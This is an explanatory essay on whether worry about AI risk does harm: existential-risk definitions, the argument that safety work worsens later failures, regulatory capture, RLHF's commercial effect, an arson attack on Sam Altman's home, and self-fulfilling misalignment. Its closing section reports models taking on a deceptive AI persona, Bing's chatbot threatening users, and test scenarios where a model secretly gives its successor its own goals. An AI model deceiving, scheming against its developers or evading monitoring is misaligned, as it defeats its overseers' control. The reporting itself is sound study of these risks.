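# Whether Concern About AI Risk Is Itself Dangerous

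## What is being claimed, and the terms it uses

The AI safety movement is a loose collection of researchers, campaigners, funders and company staff who work to prevent a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. Some members want tests and audits before a company releases a new system, others want governments to keep the most capable systems from becoming widely available, and others want development to stop. Critics reply that these efforts could themselves do great damage by handing a powerful technology to a few companies or governments, shutting out competitors, delaying medical and economic benefits, or leaving the public without the tools to defend itself.

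The argument intensified in autumn 2026. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and accused it and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". Another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade above 10%, according to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. Also in September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX called for the leading companies to slow down. By contrast, Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the technology company Palantir, called what Anthropic and OpenAI were pushing "very dangerous" and warned of an oligopoly that would control policy together with the government, according to CNA's *Anthropic investor Lonsdale says AI firms stoking fear to sway policy*. Matthew Petti, in Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026),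 accused would-be regulators of steering AI toward an "unaccountable monopoly".

### What makes a risk existential

The standard definition of an existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, which defines it as one that threatens either the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The definition therefore includes outcomes in which nobody dies.

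Extinction is only one of the four classes into which Bostrom sorts these risks. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, meaning roughly the highest productivity and control over nature that is feasible. In a flawed realisation, humanity gets there, but in a way that throws away most of the value it could have had and that nobody can later put right. (Subsequent ruination, the remaining class, covers a good start that goes permanently wrong.)

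A safety policy could end in either permanent stagnation or a flawed realisation. It would end in stagnation if governments banned advanced AI and the ban hardened into a general suppression of new technology that no later generation managed to lift. A flawed realisation could follow if they built a worldwide surveillance system to enforce the ban and nobody could ever remove the people who ran it. Bostrom counts machine superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) among the gravest dangers. He also warns, in a footnote to the 2013 paper, that coordination strong enough to monitor the whole world's population would, without adequate safeguards, bring "very significant existential risks" of its own, such as a repressive totalitarian regime.

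To count as existential, though, a loss has to be permanent. Bostrom's chart of risks excludes a short-lived global tyranny from the existential category, so a world dictatorship that fell after twenty years would not qualify, even though it would rank among the worst events in history. Nor would a ten-year halt to AI development, since Bostrom regards even a delay of several million years as brief on the relevant scale. A critic who calls a policy an existential threat therefore has to explain why nobody could undo its effects. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of possible routes from AI to civilisational disaster, likewise holds that concentrated power does not by itself establish catastrophe, and that one must also show how that power turns harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Bostrom's example of such a failure is a regime that uses ubiquitous surveillance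 and neurochemical manipulation to make its overthrow impossible.

Philosophers have not fully settled how to define existential catastrophe. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) discusses, among other choices, whether to define it as the loss of humanity's potential or as the loss of expected value, which is the total value of possible futures, each weighted by its probability. If a world government had only a one in ten chance of ever falling, humanity would arguably keep its potential, because a good future would still be possible if it fell, but most of the expected value would be gone. Someone who uses the expected-value definition will therefore consider more policies existentially dangerous than someone who requires the loss of potential to be strictly irreversible.

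### Three claims that often run together

People who say that concern about AI risk is dangerous may mean that the concern itself does harm, whatever laws follow from it. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, complains that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* contains a darker version, in which frightened democracies invoke emergency powers and suspend freedoms. Testing such claims would mean looking at how warnings affect public attention, research money and political behaviour.

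They may instead mean that a particular policy does harm. Lonsdale's claim about oligopoly and Petti's about monopoly are of this kind. The relevant evidence is about a rule's design, that is, whom it binds, what it costs to obey, and who can still compete. Policy and panic can each do damage without the other. A licensing law, for example, could do damage even if the public debate behind it was calm.

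The most ambitious claim is that the harm would be existential. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks opinions about AI risk down into chains of reasoning, found seven speakers who argue roughly this way about concentrated AI in general. In the chain it reconstructs, powerful AI ends up with a few organisations, states or a single system, whoever holds it uses it to watch and control entire populations, and superintelligence could make that control permanent. A critic of safety policy must also claim that the policy causes the concentration. Petti could be entirely right about monopoly without the harm being existential, because monopolies usually end.

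A person can make any of the three claims without thinking AI is harmless. Lonsdale says that "safety is a real thing". Bostrom is the clearer example, because he has done as much as anyone to spread worry about superintelligence. In his 2013 paper, he warns that people could exploit speculative talk of risk to justify aggression, oppressive security bureaucracies and restrictions on civil liberties, and that clumsy attempts at prevention could easily produce "a net increase in existential risk". He makes all three claims within a few sentences, even though he wants more work on existential risk.

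### The vocabulary of the policy debate

Most of the disputed policies concern frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. A model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Some companies keep the weights on their own computers and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights. Anyone can then download, run and modify the model, which is called an open-weight model, and the developer cannot take it back.

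Proliferation, a word borrowed from nuclear arms control, means the spread of an AI capability to more people, companies or states. Nonproliferation is policy meant to stop or slow that spread by restricting advanced chips, guarding model weights or limiting who may use a model.

Such policies are meant to address two dangers, misuse and loss of control. Misuse is deliberate harm that people do with the help of AI, such as a cyberattack or the making of a biological weapon. Loss of control is harm from AI systems that act against human intentions and that people cannot stop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, classifies misuse under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions. The distinction matters in practice because having fewer copies of a model reduces the number of people who can misuse it, but a single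 company with excellent security could still lose control of what it has built.

Lock-in is a state of affairs, such as a distribution of power, that people can no longer reverse. It can happen without a tyrant. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes value lock-in, in which present moral and political views freeze before humanity has had time to develop better ones. The possibility of lock-in turns an ordinary complaint about concentrated power into one about existential risk, and it explains why nonproliferation attracts so much of the criticism. Keeping a capability away from most people leaves it with a few, whose position might become permanent. Wide diffusion is also dangerous, because it may be impossible to monitor or govern a capability that everyone has. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats neither arrangement as automatically safe.

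### Risk removed against risk added

If a safety policy can reduce one existential risk and create another, the obvious test is to compare the two amounts. Here is an example with invented numbers. A policy cuts the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 7%, so it removes 3 percentage points of risk. If it adds 1 point of lock-in risk, the total falls from 10% to 8% and the policy is worth having. If it adds 4 points, the total rises to 11% and the world is better off without it. The break-even point is 3. (This treats catastrophe and lock-in as outcomes that exclude each other. If they were independent, the break-even point would be about 3.2, which changes neither verdict.)

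The risk a policy "adds" here is the difference between the risk with the policy and the risk without it. A world without the policy has its own lock-in risk, because an unregulated race might also leave one company or state in permanent control. If that risk were 5% without the policy and 6% with it, the policy would add 1 percentage point, not 6. Critics of a policy can easily describe the dangers of a regulated world in detail and forget to examine those of an unregulated one. Defenders can make the opposite mistake and count every danger the policy addresses as one it removes.

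The amount of risk a policy removes is often the harder number to estimate. Suppose the same policy cuts the risk only from 10% to 9.5%, perhaps because foreign developers ignore it. One percentage point of lock-in risk would then outweigh the benefit. An objection that a policy will not work therefore strengthens the objection that it is dangerous. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% believes that no policy can remove more than a tenth of a point, and will reject almost any policy that carries a lock-in risk, so two people who agree about a law's side effects can still disagree about whether to support it.

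The sum also assumes that lock-in and extinction are equally bad. Bostrom considers the non-lethal classes comparable in seriousness to extinction, but a reader who thinks permanent tyranny is half as bad as extinction would count those 4 points as 2, and the policy would pass after all.

Nobody has measured any of these quantities for a real policy. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* urges readers to examine the pathways to disaster and the assumptions behind catastrophe estimates that only look precise. That advice seems right, and it applies equally to estimates of lock-in. The arithmetic is useful mainly because it makes both sides name the two amounts they are comparing and explain how each would come about.

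The sum leaves out some real losses. One is the benefit that people forgo while a policy delays or restricts AI, and how much it matters depends heavily on one's moral theory. Bostrom (2003), a paper on what is lost when technological progress is delayed, starts from the view that what matters is the total number of worthwhile lives, including future ones. Galaxies last for billions of years, and ten million years is only one per cent of a billion, so on this view reducing existential risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of more than ten million years. The answer changes if our duties are mainly to people who are alive now or who will exist anyway, because many of them would die during the delay. If advanced technology might greatly extend their lives, Bostrom concludes, someone with this view has to balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe.

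The test also omits harm that is serious but recoverable. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' opinions, lists the centralisation of power among AI risks and describes the result as an unfair distribution of benefits and greater inequality, neither of which is necessarily permanent. If a law protected two companies from competition for fifteen years and the market then reopened, the law would add nothing to existential risk but could still be a bad law. A policy that passes the test may deserve rejection because of such recoverable harm, particularly if another policy would remove as much risk with less harm.

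### What a speaker's interests can settle

Much of the public argument concerns motives. The L.A. Times' *Elon abandons Trump, but AI marches on* (2026) estimates that nearly 600 Anthropic employees held stock options worth more than $100 million each when the company's shares began trading in November 2026. A company in that position might well favor rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Regulation that comes to serve the regulated companies is usually called regulatory capture. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that the proposals of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would benefit established companies, but grants that he may have some benevolent intentions.

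In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Scott Alexander (2026), a writer who defends the movement, considers the charge of a corporate plot plainly false. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company ties, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI to warn about AI and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. This is good evidence that the concern is sincere, but it doesn't show that the companies' proposals are fair to their competitors, because sincere people can still favour rules that profit their own company.

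Opponents of regulation also have financial interests. The investor Peter Thiel, who has warned that fear of AI could lead to harmful overregulation, has put money into several AI companies. New Humanist says this makes the warning easy to dismiss, but that the question is still worth asking. Financial interests also don't predict opinions very well. Lonsdale owns a small stake in Anthropic but attacks the rules that Anthropic wants, though Lonsdale has also backed defence technology companies, so the incentives are mixed.

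A speaker's interest in a claim is a reason to check it, but some claims are much easier to check than others. Anyone can read a bill and work out which companies it would bind, while hardly anyone outside a company can examine a model it has not released. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces a September post in which Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of pretending that their motives were purely altruistic, but also conceded, "I don't see what you see in the lab." When a claim rests only on the speaker's word, the speaker's interests deserve more weight, and the case for letting independent people look inside the company is stronger.

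## The argument that safety work makes the eventual failure worse

Most critics of the AI safety movement object to particular laws or to the people who would enforce them. One philosophical argument applies even to technical work that makes AI systems more reliable and concentrates no power. "AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?", a 2024 paper by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne that later appeared in *Philosophical Studies*, accepts that AI threatens humanity's existence. It concludes that safety measures may increase the threat by postponing failure until AI is powerful enough to make it catastrophic.

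### The climber and the chalk

Suppose a rock climber is certain to fall. She is four feet off the ground and asks for chalk, which will improve her grip. If she falls now, she will break a few bones. With chalk she will climb higher, still fall, and perhaps die, so it would be wrong to give it to her.

Cappelen and colleagues carry this over to AI with four premises:

1. AI will suffer a safety failure, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
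2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. If we expect things to go worse if we do something than if we don't, we shouldn't do it.

Together these claims imply that we should not provide AI safety. They don't count against ordinary precautions, such as sterilising a scalpel or locking a door, because those don't make the danger grow over time. But an AI system that seems safe may attract more money, which pays for a more powerful one.

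Whether safety work lowers expected harm depends on how likely it is to prevent failure and how much worse it makes a failure it doesn't prevent. Suppose, for illustration, that a system without safety work fails early and does 10 units of harm, while the same system with safety work either never fails or fails later and does 100. If the safety work has a 50% chance of preventing failure, the expected harm is 50 units, five times the harm without it. Safety work lowers expected harm only if that chance is above 90%. If the later failure did 20 units of harm instead of 100, the chance would only have to be above 50%.

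### Optimism, Mitigation and Holism

The paper sorts possible replies into three groups. Optimists deny that failure is certain, and they have to show that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Showing that safety work makes disasters rarer is not enough, because AI will have grown more powerful during the longer wait for the next one.

Cappelen and colleagues see three obstacles to reliable AI safety. The first, Bottlenecking, is that every safety mechanism depends on something fallible, such as a programmer, a regulator or a physical off switch, which limits its reliability. The second is the Perfection Barrier. Safety is like hitting an ever smaller bullseye, where each reduction in size can make the throw disproportionately harder, whereas doing damage takes no aim. The third, Equilibrium Fluctuation, applies even if AI itself supplies the missing skill. Even if AI's capacities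 to protect and to harm grow at the same pace, the balance between them will fluctuate, and a brief lapse does more damage the more powerful the systems are.

Mitigation means accepting that the climber will fall and putting a net under her. The paper does not object to, for example, developing antivirals against a virus that an AI is about to release. But it argues that mitigation faces the same obstacles to a greater degree, because undoing damage is harder than preventing it, just as smoothing out a ripple in a pond is harder than making one. Mitigation may also change when failures happen, according to the paper. Even if the average date stays the same, spreading failures out over time is bad when harm rises steeply, since the late ones get worse by more than the early ones get better. The paper concedes that handles fixed to the rock face would make a fall less likely and also give the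 climber something to grab on the way down, so the expected injury might be smaller even though she falls from higher up.

Holists object to judging a course of action by its first failure alone. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack fifteen times as deadly, yet you should obviously save it. The paper answers that nobody can be sure the later AI disasters will happen regardless, and that an early disaster might prompt precautions against them. Other holists hope to learn from failures, and the paper replies that if chalk is a bad idea on one climb, it is a bad idea on every climb. Others think the benefits of AI will outweigh even a final catastrophe, but the paper considers that calculation far too speculative to bet on.

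### How well the premises hold up

The argument depends most on its weakest premise, that failure is certain. The paper relaxes several of its other assumptions to allow for uncertainty, but not this one. How plausible the premise is depends partly on the time period. A constant 1% annual risk of disaster adds up to about 63% over a century and to near certainty over a thousand years. But if the risk starts at 1% and falls by a tenth every year, the total never exceeds 10%. Failure is therefore inevitable only if safety stops improving or improves too slowly, which optimists deny.

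Experts disagree about this too, as two opinions in *Why They Disagree* show. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compares permanent AI safety to writing the most complex software ever made and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, expects superintelligence to arrive gradually enough for engineers to improve the guardrails as they go. Yampolskiy's standard looks too strict, because a bug does not always lead to disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that a badly aligned system may still lack the permissions it needs to do harm, and that people may contain even a serious failure.

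Several imperfect safeguards can be very reliable together if they fail for different reasons. If three safeguards each fail one time in ten, independently, all three fail together one time in a thousand. If the same condition defeats all three, they fail together one time in ten. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines seven conditions that could defeat many safety techniques at once, so the independence that optimists need is far from guaranteed. This supports a high estimate of the risk, but not certainty. Two of the three philosophers seem to agree, since *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, sets out four ways in which humanity might survive.

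The premise that stronger systems fail worse is more plausible, at least on average. But once a failure would be fatal, making the system stronger adds little to the harm. The paper concedes in a footnote that if damage has a maximum, its argument applies only up to the point where failure might be fatal. Past that point, anything that lowers the chance of failure is worth having.

The claim that safety measures let AI grow more powerful is true of only some measures. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *AI safety a climb to armageddon* objected that the main measure safety advocates want is a halt, which would stop AI from growing more powerful. Another reader thought the argument was excellent and worried that it applied to their own research, but added that companies seem to be rushing ahead without any promising safety method. If companies would build equally powerful AI without safety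 measures, those measures are not to blame for its power. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that their conclusion might support a ban on some AI research or restrictions on hardware, but it does not support dropping safety rules while continuing to build AI.

The calculation with 10 and 100 also assumes that the larger failure won't follow the small one. But it still could if the industry fixed the fault and continued. If there were a 50% chance of that, the expected harm without safety work would be 10 plus 50, or 60, and safety work would have to prevent failure only 40% of the time to be worth doing. If the larger failure were certain to follow, the total would be 110, and safety work would be better even if it never prevented anything.

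The reply that the same reasoning applies to every climb doesn't resolve this difficulty. A climber who falls starts again from the ground. After an AI disaster, the chips, the model weights and the knowledge of how to train models would still exist, so AI development would resume from near the level it had reached before the disaster.

Governments might well intervene after an early failure, which by the paper's definition would kill at least 10,000 people and so rank among the worst industrial disasters on record. Some people who doubt that AI is an existential threat similarly hope that there will be chances to step in before AI becomes that dangerous. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) calls this the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. But to rescue the case against safety work, the intervention would have to be worldwide and lasting, and it would have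 to be one that would not have happened without the deaths. The paper that sets the 10,000-death threshold also discusses the opposite possibility, that only a severe failure would end AI development for good. It calls this idea somewhat naive but acknowledges having no decisive argument against it. If a severe failure might not be enough to end development, a milder one looks even less likely to be.

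### Whether fear of AI helped to build it

A historical version of the argument doesn't depend on failure being certain. In *How Fear Fueled the Race to Build Artificial Intelligence*, Gregory argues that the people who feared the technology most ended up hastening the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. The evidence for this is much better for OpenAI than for DeepMind.

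Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010, and TIME describes its mission as building AGI and using it to solve humanity's problems. In a Stanford GSB (2026) interview with Hassabis, the interviewer recalls the plan as solving intelligence and then solving everything else. That plan reflects scientific ambition more than fear, although Legg has long led the company's work on AGI safety. But worry about AI did help DeepMind get funding. Alton's *The end is nigh* recounts that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about superintelligence, played a part in introducing the founders to their first funder.

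Fear of AI helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk in May 2015 that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. Musk told a court in April 2026 that AI "could also kill us all" and that the attitude of Larry Page, Google's co-founder, had helped inspire OpenAI (Gold, Delouya and Maruf, 2026, *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial*). Musk was suing OpenAI at the time and had good reason to present his motives as noble, but Altman's email predates the company. In emails from early 2016, Musk also feared that DeepMind would win and leave the world under a single mind. OpenAI's founders were therefore trying to prevent a concentration of power as well as runaway AI.

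*Elon Musk's courtroom showdown with Sam Altman started this week* (Delouya, Gold and Maruf, 2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk whether he had disclosed that he was starting his own AI company when he signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause in the development of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. The question suggests that rivalry was also a motive, though a person can fear a technology and also want to own it. Musk told the court, "If we build the robots, I can make sure that they're safe," according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk calls himself a fool for giving OpenAI $38 million*. Anyone who believes that about themselves has a reason to join the AI race because it is dangerous.

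Anthropic's founders reasoned in much the same way. Mint's *The messy courtroom drama over AI’s biggest breakup* mentions that Dario Amodei had been a team lead for AI safety at OpenAI. He and several colleagues left and started Anthropic in 2021, adding another well-funded competitor. Anthropic's stated view is that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier.

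Yudkowsky has written that OpenAI's launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival". Altman, in a February 2023 post that Smoking Robot (2023) reproduces, said that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" by getting many people interested, helping DeepMind to find funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky had publicly criticised Altman's work, so the compliment was probably barbed, and it is weak evidence of how large Yudkowsky's effect was. It is better evidence that he had some effect, since Altman was there when OpenAI began.

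Nobody can observe what would have happened if these people had stayed away. Google had money, chips and researchers, and its staff invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It might have moved more slowly without a rival. Google or another large company might also have reached the same point a little later with fewer staff who worried about safety, which is why some in the movement regard the labs' founding as a success. Comparing these possibilities means estimating how much the new laboratories sped up development and how much care they added. The value of any delay also depends on what people would have done with the extra time.

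### The technique that made chatbots sellable

The results of safety research may also have sped up AI development. After its initial training, a language model continues whatever text it is given, even if that text is abusive. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further training makes the first model more likely to give answers that the second scores highly. Paul Christiano, who worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017, saw it as a first step toward AI that does what people want. In late 2022 OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months.

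Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued soon afterwards that most of this success was due to RLHF, and that the product had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He also noted that the only other laboratory with a comparable training process was Anthropic, where many staff had come from OpenAI. If he was right, RLHF might have arrived much later without safety researchers.

Christiano disagreed. He thought that a free and convenient chat window did more than RLHF to make ChatGPT popular, that training on examples of good dialogue would have worked nearly as well, and that somebody would have developed RLHF once it was commercially useful. He also argued that researchers cannot study the harder problems of alignment until they have built the simple solutions, and that withholding useful techniques makes later progress faster and more abrupt. His own "wild" guess was that his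 work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

Habryka and Christiano disagreed less once they compared numbers. Habryka estimated that ChatGPT led to about $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano was probably willing to accept that figure, which would be an increase of 2% to 5% on total investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year. Christiano estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated eight to sixteen. Both estimates were guesses about the whole product's effect, so RLHF's share is smaller.

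In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot insulted and threatened its users, which seemed to offer a natural experiment. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka took its behaviour as a sign that a chatbot without RLHF was not commercially viable. Others thought that Microsoft had trained it badly, because it repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. The case could not settle much, because it involved only one product and a guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

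Christiano thinks the stronger charge against safety researchers is that they helped train large language models at all. Several of Anthropic's future founders, including Amodei, worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI, and no one knows how long the company would have taken to build it without them.

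## Whether the warnings themselves do harm

Some of the companies that now build AI were founded partly out of fear of it, but critics more often point to other harms. Warnings of catastrophe might draw attention away from the damage AI already does, or convince somebody that violence is justified. They might also end up in the text from which AI systems learn how to behave. All of this could happen before any government acts on the warnings.

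### Attention to present harms

In May 2023 leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues replied that summer with *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in the magazine Noema. They argued that governments can pass only so many laws a year, and that academics and funders also have to choose among problems. People also take cues from one another about what matters, so they tend to focus on the same problems. If extinction becomes a global priority, they argued, surveillance, biased decision-making software and the effects of AI on workers will get less attention. Some rules meant to prevent runaway AI, such as limits on the open release of models, could even make it harder to promote transparency or prevent monopolies.

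The essay doesn't call for research on extinction to stop. It compares the danger to an asteroid strike, which could also end humanity and which governments spend relatively little on. The comparison works only if extinction by AI is very unlikely, as the four researchers believe.

We also can't conclude, just because attention is limited, which topics get less of it when people focus on extinction. Someone who reads about rogue AI may read less about football, or may become more interested in everything to do with AI, including biased hiring software.

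Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online survey experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, surveyed 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, surveyed 3,000 people split equally between the United States and Britain, and the third, in June, surveyed 4,800 Americans. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely and how serious those outcomes were.

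The catastrophe headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not reduce the ratings for immediate harms, which rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by a statistically uncertain 0.12 in the third. Even after reading about catastrophe, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

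One result points the other way. In the second experiment, the catastrophe headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after adjustment for the number of hypotheses. The third experiment found a rise of 0.11, well within what chance could produce. Its published figures imply a margin of error from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as the second experiment's looks unlikely. The title claims slightly more than the data support, but the data give little support to the distraction argument.

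The experiments measure only what individuals say in a survey, however. A participant can rate every problem as very serious, but a legislature that spends a month on one bill can't spend that month on another. Five headlines are also little exposure compared with years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI as humanlike, likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as unknown. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

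Government action in 2023 offers some evidence on whether warnings of catastrophe distract from other harms. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes and workers' rights. The British government's AI Safety Summit in November is a better example for critics of the warnings, because three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with catastrophic dangers. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle the other harms.

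Funding for work on present harms did not collapse either. The Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, received a Ford Foundation grant worth about $114,000 a year in 2021 and another worth about $443,000 a year in August 2023. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. But these sums might have been larger without the talk of extinction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* points out that ChatGPT may have caused the simultaneous rise in AI investment and fear of extinction. ChatGPT could also have increased funding for work on present harms, hiding a loss caused by the talk of extinction. The evidence rules out the possibility that this talk drew away a large share of the funding in 2023, but it may have drawn away a modest amount.

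### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Before dawn on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Security staff put out the fire, and nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, who had allegedly gone on to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. He faces state and federal charges that include attempted murder and arson, according to IBTimes UK's *Suspect Who Threw Molotov at Sam Altman's Mansion Motivated By Anti-AI Stance*.

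There is fairly direct evidence that fear of extinction was the motive. Prosecutors say Moreno-Gama believed AI could lead to "the extinction of humanity", and investigators found a plan to kill Altman and a list of other senior AI figures, according to Israel National News' *Assassination attempt targets Jewish OpenAI CEO*. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) quotes "A Eulogy for Man", an essay on his blog from before the attack, which warns of extinction and praises a "Warrior" who is willing to kill for ideas.

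These allegations had not been tested at trial by 8 July, when a judge set a date for the preliminary hearing and new details emerged about the suspect's mental health (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported in June that police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned Moreno-Gama's hotel to request a late checkout and who might have been an accomplice.

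The evidence linking Moreno-Gama to the organised safety movement is much weaker than the evidence of his motive. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more advanced AI, said he had joined its public chat server about two years earlier, posted 34 messages and had no other involvement. In December he wrote there, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act", and a moderator warned him that calls for violence would lead to a ban. After the attack, PauseAI banned him and called violence "antithetical to everything we stand for". Stop AI, another protest group, also said it did not condone any violence, according to The Zambian Observer's *A flaming Molotov cocktail hits OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home*.

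Two days after the firebombing, someone fired a shot from a car near the same house, and police arrested two people. IBTimes UK found no confirmation that the incidents were directly connected, so the shooting shouldn't count as violence over AI risk unless evidence of that motive appears.

In 2023, Richards and colleagues asked why people who took extinction seriously didn't want to bomb data centres, to suggest that few researchers really believed the danger was high. But a sincere believer also has to ask whether violence would make extinction less likely, and it is hard to see how it would. Killing one executive would leave the company, its rivals and their chips in place, and would discredit the people trying to win legislation.

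The strongest argument for blaming apocalyptic language is that someone who is sure the end is near and that peaceful methods have failed may not reason carefully. PauseAI argues nearly the opposite, that people who lack peaceful outlets are more likely to act alone. The group has an interest in saying so, but the two explanations are compatible, because the same urgent language could lead many people to sign a petition and, very rarely, lead one to use a firebomb. A single case can't show how often that happens, and IBTimes UK describes violence tied directly to anti-AI sentiment as rare. Even a successful assassination would do far less harm than an existential catastrophe.

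### Teaching AI to misbehave by describing it

The third alleged harm is that the warnings affect how AI systems themselves behave. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text, and in the process it picks up how different characters tend to behave. When a developer later tells the model that it is an AI assistant, it draws on how AI assistants are described in its training text. If those characters mostly lie, scheme and resist shutdown, the model may do the same.

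Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, suggested in March 2025 that a model trained to predict a blog post about powerful AI having bad goals becomes more likely to adopt bad goals itself. He called this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended. Such text might also teach the model how to get round the security and monitoring that researchers describe.

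Models can apply to themselves what they have read about AI. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that a company called Latent AI makes a chatbot called Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German. When a prompt told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German. During training, Anthropic's commercial model Claude 4 sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's own published research, and Anthropic had to correct this.

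Turner thinks the mechanism is probably real, but he described the problem to Transformer as "pretty hypothetical". Much of the misbehaviour researchers now see in AI resembles what safety writers predicted. The predictions may have caused the misbehaviour, the writers may simply have been right, or researchers may mainly be finding what they are looking for.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) reported the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out nearly all discussion of AI, along with stories about sinister non-human minds, which together made up about 9% of the pretraining data. They trained other models on the ordinary text plus millions of artificial articles,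 stories and papers in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and either misbehaves or behaves well. These additions made up about 1% of the training data.

The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the goals the developers specified or secretly give it the model's own. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, and the other 1,503 tested whether the effect carried over to new situations. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action after pretraining and again after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

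| Text about AI in the training data | Covered scenarios, after pretraining | New scenarios, after pretraining | Covered scenarios, after later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Nearly all of it removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Misbehaving AI added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Misbehaving AI added only at the end | 74% | 68% | 46% |
| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% |
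| Well-behaved AI added only at the end | 1% | 1% | 15% |

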